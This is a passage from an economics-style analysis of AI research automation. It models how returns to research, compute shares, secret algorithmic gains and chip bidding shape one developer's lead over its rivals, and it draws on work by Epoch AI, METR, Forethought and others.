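Estimates of the weights disagree just as much. Cunningham and colleagues note that for a developer that minimises its costs, an input's weight equals its share of spending. OpenAI's reported 2024 spending on salaries and research compute would make the weight on compute 0.59. Epoch AI's estimate of about $4.5 billion for everything except final runs would make it 0.87, and the appendix's weight on labor implies 0.33. With the AI Futures Project's ρ of −0.155, the speed limit is about 30x for a weight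 of 0.59, 2.5x for 0.87 and 1,300x for 0.33.

### Tests that could give a better answer

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the existing data are less reliable than most people realise and that experiments are the best way to improve on them. Cunningham and colleagues propose three experiments. In the most informative one, a developer would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute and compare their progress. Randomising removes the main problem with the historical data, which is that both inputs rose together, but the experiment would be expensive. A cheaper version uses AI agents in place of human researchers.

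The cheapest study would be a survey asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. The third answer would show how much progress a team would lose to duplicated work even if neither input were scarce, so that this loss isn't mistaken for evidence of a shortage in the first two answers.

A survey about doubling probably can't distinguish between the values of σ that people disagree about, though. With equal weights and no losses from duplicated work, the CES formula gives these speeds when compute stays fixed:

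| σ | ρ | Speed with twice the labor | Speed with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.33x | 2.0x |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.40x | 6.0x |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41x | 10x |
| 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.47x | 35x |

No manager could reliably tell a 1.33x gain from a 1.47x one. The predicted gains are far apart at a hundred times the labor, but no developer can hire that many more people for a trial. A developer can run a hundred times as many agents, so the cheaper experiment, with agents instead of people, may also be the better one. It would have to count the chips that run the agents separately from the chips used for experiments, and copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than people do.

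The closest thing to such a test so far is METR's July 2026 comparison of agents and people at speeding up the training of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and the returns to spending on them fell much more slowly. Extra AI labor may soon run out of useful things to do without more experiments, or those agents may just have run out of good ideas. We can't tell which from the results, because the agents' costs included both inference and experiments. METR's curve for the agents also came from a single run.

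Whitfill and Wu wrote in 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure σ. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed surveys and field experiments inside AI developers as future work, and no developer appears to have published either by late 2026.

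## How far a lead grows when compute shares stay fixed

Even before anyone runs those trials, we can calculate how much their results would matter to a race between two developers. Suppose a leader and a follower have different, fixed shares of the world's compute and learn nothing from each other's discoveries. The last assumption favours the leader, because real developers do learn from each other. Whitfill and Wu wrote their research equation for a single developer, so the two-developer results below are new calculations from it, not their findings.

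With β written for 1 − φ, that equation and the returns to research effort are

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{1-\beta}F^{\lambda} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

### Estimates of r

When AI does all the research and experiments never run short, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one interval excludes values below 1. They measured research labor by counting the people who published papers in each area. If researchers in neighbouring areas also contributed, and their numbers grew faster, the true r is lower than the estimate.

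A more serious problem is that compute grew quickly over the same years, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from more chips. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's automatically generated summary of the article, giving compute two-thirds of the weight in research cuts the returns about threefold. That would put the central estimates at roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Chan and colleagues say that scale-dependent algorithms also bias the estimates upward.

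They also give reasons why estimates of r could be too low. Most ignore improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools, and counting researchers misses gains in their quality.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to put numbers on these corrections in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They estimated r for thinking alone, with experiment compute held fixed:

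| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable researchers | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| The size of the largest training runs stops growing | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

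Their range is 0.4 to 3.6. They cut their estimate by only a quarter to account for fixed experiment compute, much less than the threefold cut above, partly because they think the most useful experiments are close in size to the largest training runs. Developers haven't been able to run more experiments of that size as compute has grown, so compute growth explains less of past progress. Someone who thinks compute growth drove most of that progress would get an estimate well below 1.

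### When experiments limit both developers

Suppose compute is a strict complement to thinking, and both developers have more AI researchers than their experiments can keep busy. Research effort then depends only on experiment compute. Let q be the leader's share of the world's compute divided by the follower's. If both use the same fraction of their chips for experiments, the leader's research effort is q times the follower's. Rearranging the research equation gives

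$$\frac{d(A^{\beta})}{dt} = \beta\theta F^{\lambda}$$

The leader's A^β therefore rises q^λ times as fast as the follower's. After both have improved a lot, their starting points hardly matter, and the efficiency multiplier tends to

$$M \to q^{\lambda/\beta} = q^{\,r}$$

If the leader has twice the follower's compute share and r is between 1.2 and 1.9, the leader's M approaches a limit between 2.3 and 3.7. With 16 times the share, the limit is between 28 and 194. The leader also has more chips, so its lead in effective compute approaches 4.6x to 7.5x in the first case and roughly 450x to 3,100x in the second.

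At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 16 times the compute of a developer with 110,000 H100-equivalents. The largest developers are much closer together in compute. OpenAI had around 1.2 times Anthropic's research compute, which would give it an M of 1.2 to 1.4 by the same formula.

Those values of r are probably too high here, because Ho and Whitfill compared progress with growth in researchers, while this case depends on growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and experiment compute each grow about threefold a year. That makes r equal to 1, so M tends to the ratio of the shares, which is 2 in the first case and 16 in the second.

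Most of the gap opens early. With a 2-to-1 split of compute and an r of 1.4, M has a limit of 2.6. It reaches 1.8 by the time the follower has doubled its efficiency and 2.5 by the time the follower has improved tenfold.

A head start fades under the same formula. Suppose the leader automates its research first and is four times as efficient as the follower when the follower catches up on automation. If they have equal shares and β is about 1, M falls from 4 to about 1.3 by the time the follower has improved tenfold. That takes about a year if the follower initially improves at five times today's rate. The leader keeps its lead only if the follower never automates. With a speed limit of 5x, the follower would then be equivalent to an automated developer with a fifth as many chips, and M would approach a value between 7 and 21.

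These limits depend on the assumption that better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need. If they do, M has no limit when r is above 1.

### Larger training runs use up the advantage

In the frontier-experiments version, research speed depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, which is proportional to K/K_train and doesn't rise with better algorithms. If a leader with twice the chips also makes its final runs twice as big, it can run only as many of these experiments as the follower, so its research goes no faster. M stays at 1 however large the leader's share is, as long as its final runs grow in proportion.

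The leader gets a model trained with twice the compute. To get faster research as well, it would have to limit the size of its training runs. Suppose the follower has 100 units of research compute and spends 10 on final training runs and 90 on experiments. A leader with 200 units that also spends 10 on final runs has 190 left for experiments, enough to run about 2.1 times as many of the same size.

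A developer can also do something in between. If a leader with q times the chips makes its final runs q^w times as big, where w is between 0 and 1, the two ratios tend to

$$M \to q^{(1-w)r} \qquad\text{and}\qquad M \times q^{w} \to q^{\,w+(1-w)r}$$

The second ratio compares the effective compute in the two developers' final runs, which determines how good their models are. In the long run, the leader gets further ahead by using its extra chips for experiments if r is above 1, and for bigger training runs if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, the choice then makes no difference. Bigger runs help sooner, though. With twice the chips and an r of 1.4, a leader that uses the extra chips for experiments stays behind one that uses them for a bigger run until the follower's efficiency has risen about 2.6-fold.

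Putting the extra chips into experiments would be a mistake if the best algorithms work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability, C, depends on training compute, T, as

$$C = \min(A, T)\times T$$

Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until the developer trains with more compute. Once two developers have both reached this limit, their capability ratio would be the square of their training compute ratio, so a 2-to-1 compute advantage would give a 4-to-1 capability gap, and a 16-to-1 advantage would give a 256-to-1 gap. The leader could not widen the gap by using more AI researchers to improve its algorithms.

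### When AI researchers can replace experiments

Chan and colleagues project what happens if neither compute nor data holds research back. In their model, research effort is proportional to A because better algorithms supply more or better AI researchers. Averaging the central estimates from Ho and Whitfill's three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of A then makes progress 1.31 times as fast. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and the second takes 3.4, and after about 17 months progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

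The 17-month figure depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. With that λ and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 37 months. But Chan and colleagues start from today's pace and leave out any immediate jump when millions of AI researchers start work. Including that jump would shorten the time.

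With two developers, the follower's chips now determine when it accelerates. At a given efficiency, the number of AI researchers a developer can run is proportional to its chips, so a developer with q times the chips goes through every stage of the acceleration q^λ times as fast. The table shows how many months each developer would need to reach ten times today's pace.

| Developer | λ = 1.40 | λ = 0.6, same r |
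|---|---|---|
| Leader | 17 | 37 |
| Follower with 1/1.2 of the leader's chips | 22 | 41 |
| Follower with half | 45 | 56 |
| Follower with a sixteenth | about 830 | about 195 |

By the time the leader reaches the tenfold pace in the first column, its algorithms have improved about 370-fold. A follower with half the chips has improved about threefold, so M is around 125, compared with a limit of 2.6 when experiments are a strict complement. If the leader's compute share is only 1.2 times the follower's, M is about 17. M keeps growing after that until the leader's software approaches a physical limit.

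When compute shares stay fixed, the size of a lead depends on when each developer automates its research as well as on how many chips it has. A follower with the same number of chips that automated its research five months later would stay five months behind, and while progress accelerates, that delay would mean a growing gap in capability. Among developers as evenly matched as the largest ones, the date of automation could matter as much as the number of chips.

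A σ of exactly 1 lies between these two cases. With equal weights on thinking and experiments, research effort is proportional to K × A^0.5. As long as r is below 2, M has a limit, but a much higher one:

$$M \to q^{\,r/(1-r/2)}$$

| Share ratio | r | Limit on M if compute is a strict complement | Limit on M if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 1.0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 to 1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 8 |
| 16 to 1 | 1.0 | 16 | 256 |
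| 16 to 1 | 1.2 | 28 | 4,096 |

At an r of 1.9, the formula gives a limit of over 200 billion for a 2-to-1 share of compute, which is too high to matter in practice. A developer would also take far longer to get near these higher limits, since each gain in efficiency adds a little to the next.

### A model in which AI never does everything

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, also set σ to 1 in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He gives labor and compute separate exponents, here a and z:

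$$\dot{A} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{a} C^{z} A^{1-\beta}$$

C is compute, L is human labor, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so their effective labor is L/(1 − f). As effective compute grows, f approaches 1 but never reaches it. Kwa calls his parameter values basically educated guesses. He puts labor's share of the two exponents at 0.12 to 0.35, so compute gets most of the weight.

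His forecast assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, rather than staying fixed. In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research by about 2032. In most simulations, algorithms are 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035.

With compute held constant in the same equation, however, progress slows with every doubling of A for any values Kwa considers plausible. Even at the most favourable end of his ranges, a doubling raises research effort's contribution to progress by a factor of about 1.18, while ideas get harder to find by a factor of at least 1.23. Kwa deliberately made several assumptions conservative and left out research taste, so he doesn't offer the model as a forecast of what happens after full automation.

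If two developers have the same human staff, then at the midpoints of his ranges M approaches about 2.5 when the leader has twice the other's compute and about 40 when it has 16 times as much. These limits are close to those for strict complements, even though σ is 1, because AI takes over tasks too slowly for better algorithms to add much labor.

### How close today's AI is to accelerating itself

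Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress already feeds on itself strongly enough to accelerate without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and find that the score rises about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They assume better algorithms have the same effect. Self-sustaining acceleration then requires

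$$r \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

where ε is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index. They take r as 1, so ε has to exceed about 0.15, or 15% more research productivity per point. A doubling of A adds about 4.5 points, so at the threshold it also doubles research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures only what people produce, and people are just one of the inputs to research.

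Kwa (2026) gives a lower figure that doesn't depend on a survey. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. He calculates that, if the code is as good as before and no wordier, coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. He notes that others at METR disagree. A doubling over the same 16 points would be about 4% per point.

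The 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms are improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. In the table, only the growth in efficiency varies, while research effort grows threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Implied r | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x (main training run only, at the largest scales) | 0.8 | 18% |
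| 3x (their assumption) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6.3x (the 4.5-month doubling that Chan and colleagues use) | 1.7 | 9% |
| 10x (the highest estimate they list for all software) | 2.1 | 7% |

The 9% estimate is about at the threshold at the rate Chan and colleagues use, and above it at the highest rate. But research effort may be growing faster than threefold now that developers use much more inference compute for research, which would raise the threshold again. The fourfold productivity gain is also an overestimate, so the evidence still leans towards AI being below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising.

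Below the threshold, the same numbers give a limit on M. If r is 1 and twice the chips means twice the research effort, a 9% gain per point limits M to about 4.9 when compute is split 2-to-1. With Kwa's 4%, the limit is about 2.6, and at 15% there is no limit.

Crossing the threshold might also produce only a temporary acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two necessary steps, only one of which AI can improve. If each step takes half the compute, cutting one step's compute to zero only doubles overall efficiency. A leader whose AI was good at speeding up code but not at designing new kinds of models could accelerate for a while and then stall with an M of 2.

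### How large a software-only acceleration could be

Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen after full automation, with compute fixed. They start from AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. Surveys, comparisons and a simple economic model gave estimates, mostly between 5x and 28x, of how much faster software would then improve. To be cautious, they chose a range of 2x to 32x with a median of 8x. After this initial speed-up, progress accelerates or slows depending on r, which falls to zero as software approaches its limits.

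In the model, those limits are 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first fully automated system. This estimate is the least certain part of the model. Part of it comes from comparing AI training with a human's lifetime of learning, which takes roughly 10²⁴ operations, and the rest comes from guesses about how much better than a human brain a learning system could be.

The results are in years of overall AI progress at recent rates, including progress from more compute. The model gives about a 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. Davidson and Houlden ask readers not to put much faith in the exact numbers. They assume a σ of 1 throughout. A σ of 0.7 would limit the speed to 5x, which is below their median for the first day.

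Their results can be extended to two developers using their λ of 0.6. Three years of progress is about a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute. If the leader makes that much progress in one year at a steady pace, a follower with half the chips ends the year where the leader was after about eight months, so M is about 10. The follower reaches the leader's year-end position about six months later. If the leader makes ten years of progress in that year, M is about 2,500, but the follower is still only about six months late in reaching the leader's year-end position.

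For a leader with 1.2 times the follower's chips, M at the end of the year would be about 2 in the first case and 11 in the second, and the follower would reach the same point about six weeks later. As the leader's software nears its limits, the follower would close the gap in efficiency, leaving the leader's larger share of the chips as its only advantage.

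## What secret gains in algorithmic efficiency are worth in chips

In practice, a follower learns the leader's methods after a delay. If it picks up each one a year late, it always has the algorithms the leader had a year ago. If algorithmic efficiency grows g-fold a year and the follower is t years behind, the leader's efficiency multiplier is

$$M = g^{t}$$

If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, a half-year lead gives an M of about 1.7, so each of the leader's chips does the work of 1.7 of the follower's. For a company with the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, that is worth another 1.3 million, slightly more than Anthropic's whole fleet.

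A half-year lead in algorithms also outweighs the gap between the two largest users of compute. OpenAI had about 1.1 times as much compute as Google DeepMind, which DeepMind could have made up by being about a month ahead in algorithms. Half a year ahead, it would have had 1.6 times OpenAI's effective compute. But making up a tenfold gap in chips takes a lead of 2.1 years if algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, or one year if it grows 10x.

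### Why the published rates differ

The value of a lead depends heavily on g, and estimates of g range from 3x to 60x a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects most of them, including one from 2024 by Ho and colleagues and one from a 2025 study, also led by Ho, that introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit.

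| Estimate | What it measures | Growth per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training only | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Mostly pre-training | 6x | 2x–50x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison of models | Mostly pre-training | 10x | 2x–400x |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | All training | 10x | 2x–50x |
| MIRI, median of its results | Catching up | 16x | |
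| MIRI, weighted average of its results | Catching up | 60x | |
| MIRI's overall judgment | Catching up | 20x | 2x–200x |

The estimates differ partly because they count different gains. The 3x figure covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning, which produced the reasoning models that work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's guess of 10x includes those stages, but it relies on judgment because developers publish too little about the compute they use for them.

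MIRI measures how fast followers catch up. For each level of average score on ten benchmarks, it finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through them. Followers can cut compute faster than leaders because they know the goal is reachable and can train on text written by a better model, which is usually called distillation. Distillation makes a model look very efficient because its training compute doesn't include what was used to train the better model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

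Distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing capability, but as Epoch AI notes, it doesn't let anyone go beyond that capability with the same compute. A leader therefore can't count it as part of M. The catch-up rate still indicates how soon a follower with less compute can repeat what the leader has done. At 20x a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute could repeat a model about nine months later. At 3x, it would need about 25 months.

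MIRI's method is noisy, because an error that understates one model's compute can set the trend for its whole capability level. The results for single levels range from 2x to about 30,000x a year. A commenter on the forum copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, which had used unusually large amounts of compute, accounted for the result. Removing them lowered the weighted average to 44x and left the median at 16x, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The commenter's own forecast for one capability level implied that the compute needed would fall about 13x over a year, though they thought benchmark scores exaggerate real progress.

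Rates of 10x or more are also hard to reconcile with how little the design of AI models has changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10x a year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI thinks better training data explains much of the gain, along with a few algorithms that help more at larger scale. Better data may be hard to keep secret, because developers buy a lot of it from companies such as Surge AI, and their rivals can hire the same suppliers.

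There is another problem with using these rates for M. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's review, says one of his papers assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated rate as much as nine times too fast, or bias it the other way. An estimate based on that assumption also can't be used to measure how far ahead the leader is. At best it supplies g, and t has to come from evidence about how quickly methods spread. For a leader's own progress, 3x to 10x is a reasonable range.

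### The leader's share of effective compute

Suppose the leader uses a share s of the world's compute and everyone else has equally efficient algorithms. Count their efficiency as 1 and the leader's as M. The leader then has sM units of effective compute for every 1 − s units that the rest of the world has, and its share of the total is

$$\frac{sM}{sM + 1 - s}$$

It has half of the world's effective compute when sM equals 1 − s, which gives a break-even multiplier of

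$$M = \frac{1-s}{s}$$

With 11% of the world's compute, OpenAI's share at the end of 2025, a leader would need an M of about 8.

| Leader's share of chips | M needed for half of effective compute | Lead needed at 3x a year | At 6x | At 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 2.7 years | 1.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 11% | 8.1 | 1.9 years | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| 17% | 4.9 | 1.4 years | 0.9 years | 0.7 years |
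| 40% | 1.5 | 0.4 years | 0.2 years | 0.2 years |

One of the rare tenfold compute multipliers that Amodei describes could be enough. If a developer with 11% of the chips kept such a multiplier to itself and could apply it to all of its work, it would have 55% of the world's effective compute. But Amodei says, in a remark that Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also quotes, that every frontier company finds such multipliers. M grows only when the leader finds bigger multipliers than its rivals do, or different ones that they don't learn about.

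The formula also treats everyone outside the leader as equally far behind, which is the assumption most favourable to the leader. If the other four big developers were behind by a factor of 2 and the rest of the world by a factor of 8, the leader would have about a third of the world's effective compute, using the estimates for the end of 2025. It would have half if everyone were behind by a factor of 8. If the other four matched its algorithms exactly, the leader's share could not exceed about 28%, however inefficient the rest of the world was. The leader therefore benefits most from secrets it keeps from its nearest rivals, who are also the best placed to find them independently.

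### What each kind of gain multiplies

Using a single M for all of a developer's chips can cause large errors, because many discoveries improve only training or only inference. If half of a developer's compute goes to customers and a tenth of the rest to final training runs, those runs use 5% of its chips. A secret that makes only the final runs four times as efficient is then equivalent to having 15% more chips. For a leader with 11% of the world's chips, using an M of 4 in the share formula gives a third of the world's effective compute, but the correct share is about 12%. This calculation undervalues the discovery in one respect, because the better model improves the work of every AI researcher that runs on it.

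Methods that save compute in training can even raise the cost of running a model. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth of the training compute of its Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, and scored higher. But it costs more to run because it writes many more tokens for each answer, so a developer that wanted to run as many copies as possible might have preferred the old model.

Inference seems to have become more efficient at about the same rate as pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a study of AI prices that covered only open models, to limit the effect of competition. After dividing out the falling price of hardware, the study found an improvement of about 3x a year.

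Cunningham and colleagues model the two kinds of efficiency separately. Better models find ways to reduce the compute that inference needs, which lets more AI researchers work on training the next model. This second loop could push progress past the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration even if better models alone weren't enough. But if the extra researchers stop finding useful improvements, inference could keep getting more efficient without the models improving. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is weak at present because the agents in METR's test soon ran out of improvements.

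Some gains also grow with the size of the training run. One example is the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which Gundlach and colleagues put at about 77-fold for the training budgets of 2017. A follower that stole such an algorithm would gain less from it than the leader because it couldn't do training runs as large, so the leader would keep some of its advantage even after the secret was out.

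### When a gain spreads to everyone

Suppose a new method reaches every developer at once, so that M is 1. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, even for the biggest spenders.

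They illustrate this with three developers and a new capability that requires a certain level of performance. At first none of them can afford it. A gain in efficiency lets the largest spender reach that level, a second gain lets a middling one reach it, and eventually an individual with a small budget does too. By then the largest spender has moved on to capabilities that the other two can't afford. Large spenders therefore reach each new capability first, even if nobody has secrets.

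The delay between them follows from the same arithmetic as before. If training budgets stay fixed and performance depends on effective compute, a follower with 1/q of the leader's compute reaches each capability

$$t = \frac{\ln q}{\ln g}$$

years later. At 3x a year, a developer with two-thirds of the leader's compute is about four and a half months behind, and one with a sixteenth is two and a half years behind. Faster shared progress shortens these delays. At 10x a year they are about two months and 1.2 years. In a world without secrets, rapid progress in algorithms brings followers closer in time, though the leader's advantage in effective compute is still q.

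Pilz and colleagues discuss several ways the pattern could break. Leaders have tended to increase their spending faster than others, which widens the gap. A ceiling on useful performance narrows it, because followers keep improving after the leader reaches the ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has improved them very little since. The paper's diagrams are conceptual and include no estimate of how steeply performance rises with spending, so the paper is better evidence for the order in which developers reach a capability than for the size of the gaps between them.

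### Whether a more efficient leader wants fewer chips

A leader that needed a quarter of the compute for the same work could, in principle, give up three-quarters of its chips. Whether it would want to depends on how quickly extra effective compute loses its value. Let K be the leader's chips, so its effective compute is AK, and suppose the value of one more unit of effective compute falls in proportion to (AK)^(−1/η). An extra chip adds A units. If the leader buys chips until the last one is worth its price, and that price doesn't change, the number it wants is proportional to

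$$K \propto A^{\eta - 1}$$

When η is above 1, better algorithms make the leader want more chips. With an η of 1.5, a fourfold gain in efficiency doubles the number it wants. When η is below 1, the leader wants fewer chips, and with an η of 0.5 the same gain halves the number.

Spending so far suggests that η is above 1. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 its spending had reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion, according to Epoch AI. Over those three years, algorithms improved perhaps 30-fold at the lowest published rate, so a developer that only wanted models as good as those of 2023 could have cut its spending to a small fraction of what it was. This is weak evidence about η, because new customers and investors would have raised Anthropic's spending even if its algorithms hadn't improved.

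An η below 1 is most plausible for work with a ceiling, such as a narrow product that is already good enough. AI research doesn't appear to have such a ceiling at present. If experiments complement thinking, a leader with very cheap AI researchers would have more ideas than it could test, so it would want more chips for experiments. It would probably try to increase its share of the world's compute rather than sell any.

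### How long a secret lasts

Rivals can learn a method by hiring the leader's staff, reading published papers or training on the leader's outputs, or they can discover it themselves. Papers have become a less important route. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that efficiency gains were by then spreading mainly through employees who switched companies. They also mention espionage, in which a thief takes a model's parameters and so gets its capabilities without having to learn how the leader made it.

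If every method reaches the follower after a delay of t years, M can't rise above g^t, however many discoveries the leader makes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) has some evidence about the delay. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, an academic team that knew only the outline of its design released a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Several developers built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, and Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic did so about two weeks after o1 was announced.

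A seven-month delay limits M to 1.9 if algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, and to 3.8 if it improves 10x. Epoch AI notes that a follower also needs time, perhaps three months, to train a new model using what it has learned. That raises the limits to 2.5 and 6.8, still below the 8 that a leader with 11% of the chips would need for half of the world's effective compute. However, these delays are counted from the leader's release, and the leader may have had the method for some time before that. OpenAI had probably finished o1 well before announcing it, for example. The true lead could therefore be longer than the public record suggests.

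Epoch AI mainly asked whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. A developer with less compute could try to invent better methods than the leaders, and a shortage of chips pushes it to find efficient ones, as DeepSeek did. But the leaders can test more ideas and pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice what DeepSeek pays, even after adjusting for the cost of living. The modern language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google.

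Followers benefit from learning the leaders' methods, but the leaders also read the papers that compute-poor developers publish and hire their researchers. Epoch AI cites one finding from other industries that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, which suggests a benefit far too small to cover a tenfold gap. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that followers can't simply adopt the leaders' findings.

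Training on the leader's outputs is the route Epoch AI takes most seriously. DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into smaller ones with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax's alleged exchanges with Claude could have supplied around 100 billion. Smaller copies lose more of the original's ability. R1 scored 71.5% on a set of difficult science questions, while a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Copies can also do well on popular benchmarks but worse on other work, and they still need their own reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings.

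Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that copying narrows a tenfold compute gap several times over without closing it. If "several" means three to five, the remaining gap in effective compute is between 2x and 3.3x, or eight to thirteen months of progress at 3x a year. DeepSeek may have done better than that with R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and offers a speculative figure ten times as high for o1, whose scores R1 approached on some benchmarks. DeepSeek's methods for repeating o1 were apparently more efficient than the ones OpenAI first used. But repeating a model is much easier than building it first, and being able to repeat o1 wouldn't have let DeepSeek train its successor.

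These delays all come from a period of ordinary progress. If AI automates the research and algorithms improve 1,000-fold in a year, as in the case where software compresses three years of progress into one, a seven-month delay would allow an M of about 56. A leader with 11% of the chips would reach the break-even M of 8 by keeping its methods secret for about three and a half months. Whether a limited share of compute holds the leader back then depends on whether leaks speed up along with the research. Staff would probably not change jobs faster, and fewer people might understand the new methods if AI systems found them. But a follower's own AI researchers could rediscover a method faster than people can, especially once they knew it worked.

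The leader could also stop others from copying its outputs by keeping its best model to itself. But it would then earn nothing from selling access to that model, just when it would want money for more chips.

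## Whether a leader can outbid its rivals for chips

A leader has an advantage over its rivals in bidding for chips because it gets more out of each one. If a chip earns the leader $8 an hour and a rival $4, the leader can pay $5 an hour for it and still profit, while the rival would lose money. Chips would then move to the leader, so a lead in algorithms would raise its share of the world's compute as well as its efficiency multiplier, M.

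### An auction with two bidders

Suppose a leader and a follower share a fixed supply of 100 chips. They start with equally good algorithms and 50 chips each. A developer uses its first chips for its best customers and most promising experiments, so by the previous section's formula the most it would pay for one more chip is proportional to

$$p = A\,(AK)^{-1/\eta}$$

Take η as 1.5, and suppose the leader becomes four times as efficient. With 50 chips each, one more chip is now worth about 1.6 times as much to the leader as to the follower, so the leader outbids it. Each chip the leader wins is worth less to it than the one before. The follower gives up its least valuable work first, so it values its remaining chips more. The bidding stops when both would pay the same for the next chip, which happens when

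$$\frac{K_L}{K_F} = M^{\eta-1}$$

The ratio is 2 in this example, so the leader ends up with 67 chips and the follower with 33. The price of a chip rises by 31%, and the leader's effective compute is eight times the follower's instead of four.

| M | Leader's share if η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 16 | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

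The leader would buy every chip only if each extra chip were worth at least as much to it as the last. That is most plausible when the two developers sell the same service to the same customers, who then buy from whichever is cheaper. The formula also makes the follower's first few chips extremely valuable, so the follower always buys some. A real follower would stop buying once a chip cost more than its best use could earn.

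Bidding lowers the M that a leader needs for half of the world's effective compute. If every chip went to the highest bidder, the break-even multiplier would be

$$M = \left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/\eta}$$

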